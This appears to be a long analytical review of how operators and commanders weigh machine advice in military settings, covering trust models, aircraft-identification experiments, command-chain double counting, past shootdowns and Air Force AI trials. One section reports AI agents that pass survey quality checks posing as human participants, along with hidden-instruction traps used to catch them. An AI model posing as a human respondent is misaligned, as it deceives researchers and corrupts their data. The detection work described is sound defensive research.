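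Open-system models combine the two. In physics, an open system is one that interacts with its surroundings, which makes its quantum behaviour fade. The version that Humr and Canan fitted has this general form:

change in the person's state = (1 − *α*) × quantum part + *α* × Markov part

The model is purely quantum when *α* is 0 and purely Markov when *α* is 1. At values in between, the person's state usually wavers at first and then settles. For the delegation ratings, Humr and Canan chose 0.21 for *α*, along with four other parameters and 21 levels of willingness to delegate.

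The fit gives little reason to prefer this model. It fit less well for the shorter rating stages, where the wavering should have been clearest. The sums of squared errors were 248 for people who judged the annotation and 274 for those who only acknowledged it. If these are in points on the 100-point scale and cover the seven lengths of rating stage, the typical error was about 6 points. Humr and Canan report an improvement on earlier modelling but no comparison with a Markov model alone. They also acknowledge that the mathematical setting they preferred does not keep the model's state valid over the whole period. The rises and falls in delegation probably came from differences between the pictures, so the model may be wrong to treat them as changes over time.

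In *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions*, Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2023) followed people's judgements over a longer period. Seven participants decided whether each of 560 faces was real or AI-generated, and after each decision saw an answer they believed came from an AI. The experimenters set this answer to agree with the participant's on 75 per cent of trials and disagree on the rest, whatever the correct answer was. After every 28 trials, participants rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100.

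The paper presents results for only one participant, whom Roeder and colleagues describe as representative. They divided the ratings into 11 levels, each about 9 points wide, and chose the parameters by exploring different values instead of formally fitting the models. When both models started with all levels equally likely, the typical error was 0.92 levels for the Markov model and 0.97 for the quantum model. When both models started near the participant's first rating, the error was 1.0 for the Markov model and 0.92 for the quantum model. Roeder and colleagues then allowed the quantum model to move directly between the highest and lowest levels, to represent a sudden loss of confidence. They thought the predictions looked better, but the error rose to 1.28.

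They conclude that the quantum model predicted the ratings better, but it had the smaller error in only one of these three comparisons, by less than one point on the original scale. They put more weight on the pattern over time. The participant's ratings fluctuated at first, which fit the quantum model, and later settled, which fit the Markov model, so they suggest an open-system model. But ratings could also settle for the simpler reason that a few disagreements can change someone's estimate of an AI's reliability much more early on than after hundreds of trials.

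Roeder and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the brain and found a larger response when the AI disagreed with the participant. They suggest this could be a sign of disturbed trust, but acknowledge that rare events usually produce such a response, and disagreements were rarer than agreements. Even a clear link with trust would not show how the AI's answer changed a person's view of the face.

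### Whether the choice of model changes the advice

Most of the practical advice in this literature does not depend on quantum theory. For example, Humr and Canan suggest that people decide before seeing the AI's output. Anchoring and Kunar's mammogram results are already reasons to consider this. Quantum models and their rivals also both allow that asking an operator to classify an aircraft may affect what the operator does next, so designers should test such a question before adding it to a system.

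The models could lead to different advice for an operator who cannot decide. *A Quantum Decision Approach for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty that more information can reduce from what it calls ontic uncertainty, which remains however much the person knows. In the quantum account, ontic uncertainty ends when the person makes a judgement. If this is why an operator is hesitating, asking them "Is this aircraft hostile?" might help more than displaying another radar reading.

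That advice would be risky on present evidence, because an operator who settles the question may get it wrong. None of the model comparisons tested whether asking people for a judgement made their judgements more accurate. An experiment could give some undecided operators more radar data and ask others to classify the aircraft, then compare how often each group identified it correctly.

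## Aircraft identification before and after advice, and what online samples can show

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or enemy, a task closer to an air-defence operator's work than judging faces or annotated photographs. Participants then received a recommendation and could change their answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, who will become Army officers. Comparing the two groups offers a rare test of whether results from the public hold for military personnel.

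### The task and its nine conditions

Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and something hid part of the aircraft. The last five rounds were harder, with one of the three features completely hidden.

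After their first answer, participants saw a recommendation and a reminder of their choice, and then gave a final answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, which the researchers call high and low confidence. These combinations made eight conditions. In the ninth, a control, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

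The "confidence" here describes how well tested the adviser was, not its certainty about a particular aircraft. It was also unrelated to accuracy, which the researchers varied at random, so even the "extensively tested" AI was right only about half the time. Participants had no good way to discover this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds.

### The public in nine countries

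The polling firms YouGov and Delta Poll recruited about 1,000 people in each country in 2022. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a score between 0 and 1. Their model predicts that people with the lowest score change their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people in the middle and 16 per cent for people with the highest score. They liken the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

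The data give little support for the right-hand end of this curve. According to the published coefficients, the model reaches 16 per cent only at a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the model predicts about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no AI background.

Treating the curve as a measure of automation bias is also a problem, because it counts all changed answers, whether the person corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer. A separate analysis shows how many changes were improvements. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes were improvements when AI background was low, compared with nearly 70 per cent when it was high. So people who knew more about AI may have been better at recognising good advice, which is different from relying on it less.

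Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for military personnel on this task, because relatively junior people identify aircraft and the researchers saw no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. The cadets provided a test of that argument.

### Cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey. They received a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the points for the course. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

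| Measure | Public (702 people) | Cadets (236 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed answer, high-confidence adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, low-confidence adviser | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice, easier rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Kahn and colleagues report two different sets of overall switching rates and do not explain the difference. The text gives 11.6 per cent for the public and 6.5 per cent for the cadets, but the summary tables give 23 and 14 per cent. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as the public did.

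The last row of the table is the most useful because it covers only rounds in which participants could have checked the AI's answer against the picture. Its estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets. In a second version of the model, the gap between the groups is 10.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 18 points. The cadets were probably less easily misled than the public, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

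Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no reliable difference in either group. The cadets, however, changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to the information they had, although doing so could not have made them more accurate in this experiment.

### What happened after right advice

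Kahn and colleagues also report rates of algorithm aversion, their term for rejecting correct advice from the AI. The rates were 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets. Because these are similar, Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them accept good advice.

The underlying counts cast doubt on this. The percentages are shares of 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, which is about the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice, right or wrong. The AI should have been right in roughly half of those rounds, or 796 and 258. The 718 and 229 cases of "aversion" would then make up about nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice, which is plausible only if they include people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

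Subtracting these cases leaves about 78 rounds for the public and 29 for the cadets in which right advice led someone to correct a mistake, or 10 and 11 per cent of the rounds with right advice. The cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct, so similar rates would mean they made better use of good advice. But the estimate is fragile, because if the AI happened to be right in 20 more or 20 fewer of the public's rounds, the 78 would become 98 or 58. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 23 per cent switching rate in the summary tables. Kahn and colleagues could resolve the uncertainty by analysing only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer.

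### Why the cadets may have held firm

Guessing between two possible answers gives a score of 50 per cent. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, on clear pictures with no time limit, so many of them had little reason to defend their first answer.

Suppose participants believed the AI was right 70 per cent of the time and that its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. An average cadet, who was right 77 per cent of the time in practice, should then keep an answer that the AI contradicts, while an average member of the public should always switch to the AI's answer. The public's higher rate of following wrong advice therefore need not be automation bias.

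By that standard the public may even have been too stubborn. They could follow wrong advice only when their first answer was right. If their first answers were right in 52 per cent of the easier rounds, as in practice, they switched to the AI's answer in about a third of the rounds in which it wrongly contradicted them. For cadets, who scored 77 per cent in practice, the same calculation gives about a tenth. The two groups may therefore have differed more than the published rates suggest, partly because the public were less accurate on their own and had more reason to defer to the AI.

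The difference between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, since someone who guesses will get four or five right almost one time in five. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the difference in skill.

The groups differed in other ways. The cadets were 72 per cent men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample, and they attended one American institution, while the public lived in nine countries. The cadets took the survey three years later. They were also more sceptical about AI. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the result but acknowledge that they cannot show it. Showing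 it would take an experiment that trained some cadets before the task and others after it.

### Revision and first impressions

The answer a person gives before any advice shows how they judged that aircraft without help, so a later change in their answer is easier to interpret than a difference between two groups. In the terms used earlier, this first answer is an interim judgement that the machine has not influenced.

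For the same reason, the design cannot show how a machine's recommendation affects a person's first look at an aircraft. Participants have already studied the wings and tail and chosen an answer before the recommendation appears. If the label came first, it might direct their attention to one feature or lead them to stop after checking two. Choosing an answer first may also make people reluctant to change it, and the reminder of their choice could add to that reluctance.

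An invented example shows how much it could matter whether operators first answer before or after seeing the machine's advice. A hundred operators look at an airliner, and 30 wrongly call it hostile. The machine then labels it hostile, and seven of the other 70 change their minds, which brings the total to 37. If another hundred operators see the label before they answer, perhaps 50 of them will call the airliner hostile. The label would then have raised the error rate by 20 percentage points, but an experiment that measured only changed answers would have found a rise of seven.

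The aircraft experiments could also overstate how much the machine's advice led people to revise their answers. People may change an answer simply because they are asked again, especially if they guessed the first time. The control condition offered no second chance, so the experiments did not measure how many answers people would have changed without advice. A better control would repeat the question without offering a recommendation.

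The design does not record when a person becomes more confident without changing the answer and, as Kahn and colleagues point out, it cannot detect errors of omission.

Experiments where the machine goes first have the reverse problem. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), participants searched 15 simulated buildings in each of three missions. A robot surveyed each building, reported whether it contained gunmen, and recommended light or heavy armour before the participant chose. Searching took about 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury.

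Akash and colleagues recorded whether people followed the recommendation and how long they took, and used these as signs of trust and workload. But without a first answer from the participant, following the recommendation may only mean that the person would have chosen the same armour anyway. The choice is also little evidence of what the person believed, because someone who thinks the robot is probably wrong about the gunmen may still put on the heavy armour. If only time matters, heavy armour is the better choice whenever the chance of gunmen is above 20 per cent, since at that chance the expected delay from injury is 4 seconds, which equals the time saved by wearing lighter armour.

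The assisted trials in the 2020 face experiment also showed people the machine's answer before they gave their own, so the unassisted trials are especially important there. Researchers could combine the two kinds of design by showing everyone the same aircraft, randomly assigning people to answer before seeing the machine's answer, after seeing it or without it, and asking for a probability each time.

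### What online recruitment does well

Online recruitment makes such an experiment affordable. Horowitz and Kahn collected 90,160 classifications, enough to detect that a well-tested adviser raised switching by less than 2 percentage points. No academy could supply enough cadets for that. Random assignment is also as sound online as in a laboratory. When researchers assign participants to advisers at random, a difference between the conditions is unlikely to come from differences between the groups of people, even if the sample as a whole is unusual.

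Even with random assignment, inattention can shrink the measured effect. If 40 per cent of participants click through without reading the recommendation, a 10-point effect among those who do read it will appear as 6 points. Inattention may also have lowered the public's practice scores, but it probably does not explain them fully, because only about 7 per cent of the public could have been trying if everyone who tried had matched the cadets and everyone else had guessed.

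The rest of the setting was equally unlike work at a radar console. Participants had five practice pictures instead of months of training. A wrong answer had no consequences for them, and the "team member" who advised them was a line of text. No superior would act on their answer or ask them about it afterwards. Most of this was also true of the cadets, so comparing the groups cannot show what effect higher stakes or a real chain of command would have.

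### Machines among the participants

Chatbots are a particular concern in experiments on machine advice because a participant who consults one gets advice from a second machine, and the experimenter does not know what it recommended. If software completes the whole survey, the answers do not come from a person at all.

Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that the second of these is possible. He built an AI agent that passed 99.8 per cent of data-quality checks over 6,000 trials. Lin (2026) argues in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that researchers can no longer treat careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data.

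How often survey answers come from AI depends heavily on where researchers recruit. The 2020 face experiment and most of the 2024 delegation experiment used Mechanical Turk, which later audits have consistently ranked worst. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of chatbot use in typed answers to a survey about drones and privacy that they ran in the summer of 2025. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave people on seven platforms tests to catch AI agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a third audit, by Andrew Gordon and colleagues, of 13 survey companies.

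| Audit | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and Malkin | People with suspected chatbot text | Over 80% | Under 10% on Prolific |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five tests | 41% | 6% on Prolific to 20% on Qualtrics |
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses flagged as probably not human | About 16% | Under 1% across 12 companies |

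The results of the three audits cannot be meaningfully averaged, because each audit counted something different. Xu and Malkin had only about 50 people in each group and no proof of who had used a chatbot. People can fail Zhang and colleagues' tests by pasting text, and 2.4 per cent of the people they tested in person failed. Prolific, a recruitment company with an obvious interest in the result, funded Gordon's audit and supplied the detector. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the detector because the company has not released it. Gordon thinks the flagged responses came mostly from crude, older bots, because those responses showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots he tested did better than people.

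The best evidence on AI use in Prolific surveys comes from direct observation. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 survey submissions. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1 per cent of the submissions. About 68 per cent of the workers had done so at least once, but 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not observe. The rate among Prolific workers in general could be lower, because many of them use ChatGPT less.

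*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a much higher figure. In a Prolific pilot, 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. But copying a question does not prove that anyone pasted it into a chatbot, and a page that asks for writing gives people more reason to seek help than most surveys do.

None of these rates can be applied to the earlier experiments. The 2020 face study came before chatbots were in common use, although simpler bots and careless workers were already a problem on Mechanical Turk. The 2024 participants judged a picture by moving a slider, so they had less reason to consult a chatbot than if they had been asked to write text. Researchers can no longer repeat either study with the same pool of workers, because Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk,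 *Closure FAQs*, 2026). If a new version on Prolific gives a different result, the change of participants could be one reason.

Contaminated data can push a result in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which an effect shrank by a tenth when 10 per cent of responses involved AI, and another in which AI involvement in 4.4 per cent of responses inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found a real example when they asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 in the Mechanical Turk sample, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Gaps of 2 or 3 points, such as the one in the 2024 experiment, are the most vulnerable to this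 kind of error.

### Which checks still work

Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents. Five tests caught many agents while wrongly flagging few people:

- typing records, which reveal text that appears too quickly, too evenly or with too few keystrokes;
- a question in several parts that software can answer but hardly any person can, known as a reverse shibboleth;
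- a hidden instruction, in transparent text that only software reads, to choose an unlikely option;
- a similar hidden instruction to type something unusual;
- reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how a visitor behaves on the page.

The tests left off this list include an ordinary attention check, a question asking participants whether they are an AI, and a question asking whether they have done something impossible. Some were rejected because AI agents passed them, and others because more than 16 per cent of real people failed them. A researcher without a human comparison group would have mistaken those people for machines.

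Typing records were the most effective single test. They flagged every agent that worked alone without advance knowledge of the tests, and nobody in the in-person group. One commercial product escaped all five tests a third of the time when a person helped it. An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that the tests never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

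These tests detect software that takes a survey alone better than they detect a person who asks a chatbot about one question. Fixed-choice questions do not solve that problem, since about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included a choice, rating or exact answer, which Prolific's own detector does not examine. Rejection does not deter workers either, since researchers approved and paid for 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions. Because a few workers cause most of the problem, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's record across many studies.

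When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they saw fewer signs of chatbot use but got worse data. They recommend recording keystrokes and asking at least one open question as an attention check. An aircraft experiment in which participants only click would have no typing to record, so its designers could ask them to describe in a sentence what they saw. A limit of 7 or 10 seconds per picture also leaves little time to consult a chatbot, though it would not stop an automated agent.

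### From the public to officers

Two predictions about a military group based on the public's results would have been correct for the cadets. The first is that wrong advice leads some people to abandon a right answer, although the missing second-chance control makes this less certain. The second is that people revise more for a well-tested adviser, but this prediction required the full public sample of 9,000. The effect was too small to see in the 702 younger people, who resembled the cadets more closely, so the full sample predicted its direction better than the smaller, more similar group did.

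Predicting the cadets' results from the public sample would have overestimated one effect and underestimated the other. The public followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets, but the description of the adviser's testing changed the cadets' switching rate by 3.9 points and the full public sample's by only about 1.7. Halving every public figure to allow for military training would have improved the first prediction and made the second worse.

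The curve for AI background did not transfer well either. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were further along it towards good judgement, because their average score was 0.41 and the public's was 0.25. But the coefficients from the earlier study put the peak in switching at a score of about 0.42, so the cadets should have changed their answers slightly more often than the public. The two studies calculated the score a little differently, which could account for some of the mismatch. However, AI background also did not predict who followed wrong advice when Kahn and colleagues analysed both groups together.

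Cadets are still only a stand-in for officers. They were about 22 years old, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. Experience could even reverse some effects, as it may have done in the news-article experiment described earlier, where the platform's top-ranked and ordinary workers moved in opposite directions. Responsibility could do the same. Officers have a reason to follow the machine if they will have to explain why they overruled it, but also a reason to check again if they will be held accountable for shooting down an airliner.

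## How one altered picture affects a command

In the experiments described so far, participants saw a machine's answer and gave their own, and nobody else had to rely on what they said. In a command, other people use a person's answer as evidence. They have often seen the machine's answer too, so they may count it twice, once directly and once through the answer it influenced.

### From the label to the order

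In the earlier example, the radar operator started with odds of 7 to 3 (70 per cent) that the aircraft was hostile. The operator then treated a machine's reading of the same radar data as new evidence, and raised the odds to 28 to 3 (about 90 per cent).

The operator reports this figure to the commander, who can also see the machine's label on the common operating picture. The commander treats the report as the operator's own reading of the radar and the label as a separate reading by the machine, and so multiplies the odds by four again, to 112 to 3, or 97 per cent. If the rules require 95 per cent certainty to fire, the commander orders the launch, although the evidence still supports only 70 per cent.

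| Stage | Odds | Belief | Correct belief if the machine re-read the operator's data | Correct belief if the machine had its own sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator reads the radar | 7:3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Operator counts the label | 28:3 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Commander counts the label again | 112:3 | 97% | 70% | 90% |

If the machine had its own sensor, the operator would be right, but the commander would still be wrong. The commander cannot detect the mistake from the report, because "90 per cent" does not show how much of the operator's certainty came from the radar and how much from the label. If a staff officer between them counted the label once more, the odds would rise to 448 to 3, or more than 99 per cent, even though no one had learned anything new about the aircraft.

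These figures assume that everyone gives full weight to the label and the previous person's report. If the operator and the commander used the lower average weights of the radiologists described earlier, the operator would reach 75 per cent and the commander 79, and nobody would fire. But those radiologists worked alone, and a commander may treat a trained operator's report differently.

The order to fire can also influence the operator who made the first report. If the operator still has doubts, they may assume that the commander knows something more, even though in this example the commander's certainty came entirely from the operator and the label.

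### Agreement between people who saw the same output

Suppose the commander asks for a second opinion, and two operators both call the aircraft hostile. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will call an attacker hostile 64 per cent of the time and an airliner hostile 4 per cent of the time, so their agreement is 16 times as likely for an attacker as for an airliner. But if both repeat the label from a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, their agreement is only 4 times as likely for an attacker, which makes it no stronger evidence than the label alone.

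| How the two operators reached "hostile" | How many times likelier their agreement is for an attacker | Chance that the aircraft is hostile, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each judged it separately | 16 | 94% |
| Each copied the machine half the time and otherwise judged separately | 8.5 | 89% |
| Both copied the machine | 4 | 80% |

The commander hears the same two answers in all three cases. An opinion from another ship may add just as little if that ship's display gets its labels over the same network.

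A commander learns more when an operator disagrees with the machine than when the operator agrees. For example, suppose the operator in the middle row, who copies the machine half the time, reports to a commander who already knows that the machine has labelled the aircraft hostile. If the operator agrees, the commander should multiply the odds that the aircraft is hostile by only 1.5. If the operator calls it an airliner, the commander should divide those odds by four, because an operator who contradicts the label must have judged the aircraft separately. A commander who counts votes would give the two answers equal weight.

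### Three accidents

Discussions of machine advice often bring up three military accidents, but in two of them no machine gave wrong advice.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' account of his findings, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data from the ship's Aegis air-defence system and concluded that the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter. The captain judged it a threat and ordered the crew to fire two missiles.

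The machine's data were right. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* points out that the ship's screens displayed them clearly, and that at least one other American ship nearby had the same data and interpreted them correctly. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* reports that the USS *Sides* judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. It also describes a second misreading, in which people aboard the *Vincennes* reported a Mode II identification signal, associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, when the airliner was transmitting Mode III.

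The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon later planned to modify the devices that displayed critical information on approaching targets, so the design of the displays may have contributed to the downing of the Airbus. But *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a Pentagon official told ABC News the inquiry had found that the Aegis system functioned well and human error was mainly responsible. The error was a failure to take in correct information, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

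The accident is better evidence of how a mistaken picture travels. The Pentagon faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he passed to the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. A similar picture then appeared in the first public account by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares it with Fogarty's findings:

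| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Crowe later told reporters that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to rule out that the aircraft had come to join the fighting. By then the captain was apparently looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless, so missing information counted against it.

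In the second accident, on 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters' identification equipment did not receive the steady reply that would have marked the helicopters as friendly. The pilots flew past to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and fired. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft had tracked the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the pilots.

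The machine showed the pilots only that the helicopters had not replied, and no machine labelled the helicopters hostile or recommended an attack. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy because a friendly aircraft may have its equipment set to the wrong code. It may have led the pilots to expect an enemy when they checked visually, but the accident alone is not enough evidence that it did.

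Both accidents can even support the case for adding a machine. In their master's thesis, *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate*, US Marine Corps majors Barton and Chuprevich (2022) use them to model what an AI might have contributed. In one model, the AI authenticates aircraft before the Black Hawks are misidentified. In others, it manages communication within the crew of the *Vincennes*.

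The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit the concern about machine labels much better. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed a missile was coming towards them and fired. The wrong label appeared on the screen before the crew had settled on one themselves, and they had little time to check it. The false tracks and short veto period that Cummings and colleagues describe would have made checking harder still.

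Even so, an accident has no comparison group, so it cannot show how the crew would have interpreted the same track without the label. A launch also does not always show what the operators believed, because Patriot's automatic mode fires whether the operator is convinced or still undecided when the veto period ends.

### When people are overloaded

The *Vincennes* crew had correct data but were under severe stress during a gun battle with Iranian boats. A machine that drew their attention to the aircraft's climb might have helped them, though more data probably would not have.

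The main argument for decision support, and a strong one, is that an operator without a machine's advice may have a poor picture of the situation for other reasons, as the simulation with 16 Tomahawk missiles showed. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the US Air Force's trials of such aids, argues in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that current command systems leave the whole burden of complex decisions on people. In one of those trials, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans for a battle, and evaluators considered only 48 per cent of their plans viable and tactically valid (Breaking Defense, 2026).

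Suppose overload cuts an operator's accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent. A machine that is right 80 per cent of the time would then help even an operator who always copied it. But if everyone in a command copies the same machine, they will all be wrong about one aircraft in five, and nobody will object. Ten operators judging separately would almost never all be wrong about the same aircraft, even at 60 per cent accuracy, so somebody would usually object to a mistake.

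### What armed forces were testing in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force has published the most figures. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software developers build tools alongside battle managers, who then try them in simulated combat. The three trials in 2025 each covered one part of the work, and a larger trial called MASH combined the parts in May 2026.

| Trial | What the tools did | Speed or volume | Quality |
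| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1 (2025) | Identified possible actions | Teams handled twice as many problems | Three times as many valid solutions; machine errors on par with human error |
| DASH 2 (2025) | Matched weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options | On par with people |
| DASH 3 (2025) | Generated full plans, or "courses of action" | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |
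| MASH (2026) | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's estimate | Analysis still under way in July 2026 |

These are official figures, mostly from press releases. The DASH 1 figures come from an Air Force statement quoted by Breaking Defense, and the DASH 2 figures come from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The DASH 3 results come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint to Ensure Mission Dominance* gives the estimate for MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) describes the state of the analysis.

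The impressive gap between 97 and 48 per cent is between the best tool and typical human performance. An average across all seven teams' tools would be a fairer comparison. In DASH 2, one company's recommendations were valid only about 70 per cent of the time, although the trial's director told DefenseScoop that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. DASH 3's organisers observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but Breaking Defense contrasts that trial with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic DASH 2 press release with an official's more measured assessment at a conference days later.

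These were trials of prototypes. In September 2026, ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported on a further DASH event, in which a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew. The organisers designed the process so that successful tools could move to classified networks for operational use.

Language-model aids are at an earlier stage in the Brazilian Air Force. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system that runs without an internet connection and answers questions about a manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets. For each question, it retrieves 20 passages and gives at most five of them to the language model, which cites its sources in the answer. An analyst can check the cited passages but might not notice if the system left out a relevant one.

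A pilot study compared the system with four image analysts on a ten-question test. The system and the analysts both scored 8 out of 10, but the system took 7.1 minutes and the analysts took 26.5 on average. The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the mental demand of this task at 6 out of 7, which is some evidence that they could use help. None of them used the system, so the pilot cannot show whether it would improve or distort their understanding of an image.

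### Whether the trials measured awareness

The published DASH results do not include a measure of situational awareness. For DASH 2, the Department of War lists speed, quantity and quality, along with data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork. ExecutiveGov mentions workload data from the September event. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the series is meant to show how far AI tools can reduce decision time and improve decision quality.

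A valid plan is weak evidence that the person who approved it understood the situation. If the best DASH 3 tool produces valid plans 97 per cent of the time, an operator could approve every plan unread and still appear to perform well. Failing to understand the situation would matter in the other 3 per cent of cases, or when the simulation left something out. The DASH 3 simulation, for example, did not fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

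Participants' comments are about trust and confidence. AFCEA, the association that publishes SIGNAL, reports that the DASH 1 tools helped people process information faster and more confidently. One lieutenant in DASH 3 said some outputs were about "80% solutions", which increased her trust. She called the AI's work a good starting point, but starting points can also cause anchoring. Her comment suggests that she noticed the plans' faults, but it cannot show whether she would have thought of a different plan without the AI's work.

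DASH 1 nearly had a design that could have answered the question. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario without help and then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. If the researchers had paused both phases to ask SAGAT questions about the situation, they could have compared the answers. They would also have needed to reverse the order for half the crews, because people may do better in the second phase just from practice.

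### More options, fewer interpretations

MASH produced what its director, Colonel John Ohlund, called a "menu of decisions" for the commander. The first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out those actions, and the third added the support each would need. DefenseScoop reports that the tools also identified and categorised objects.

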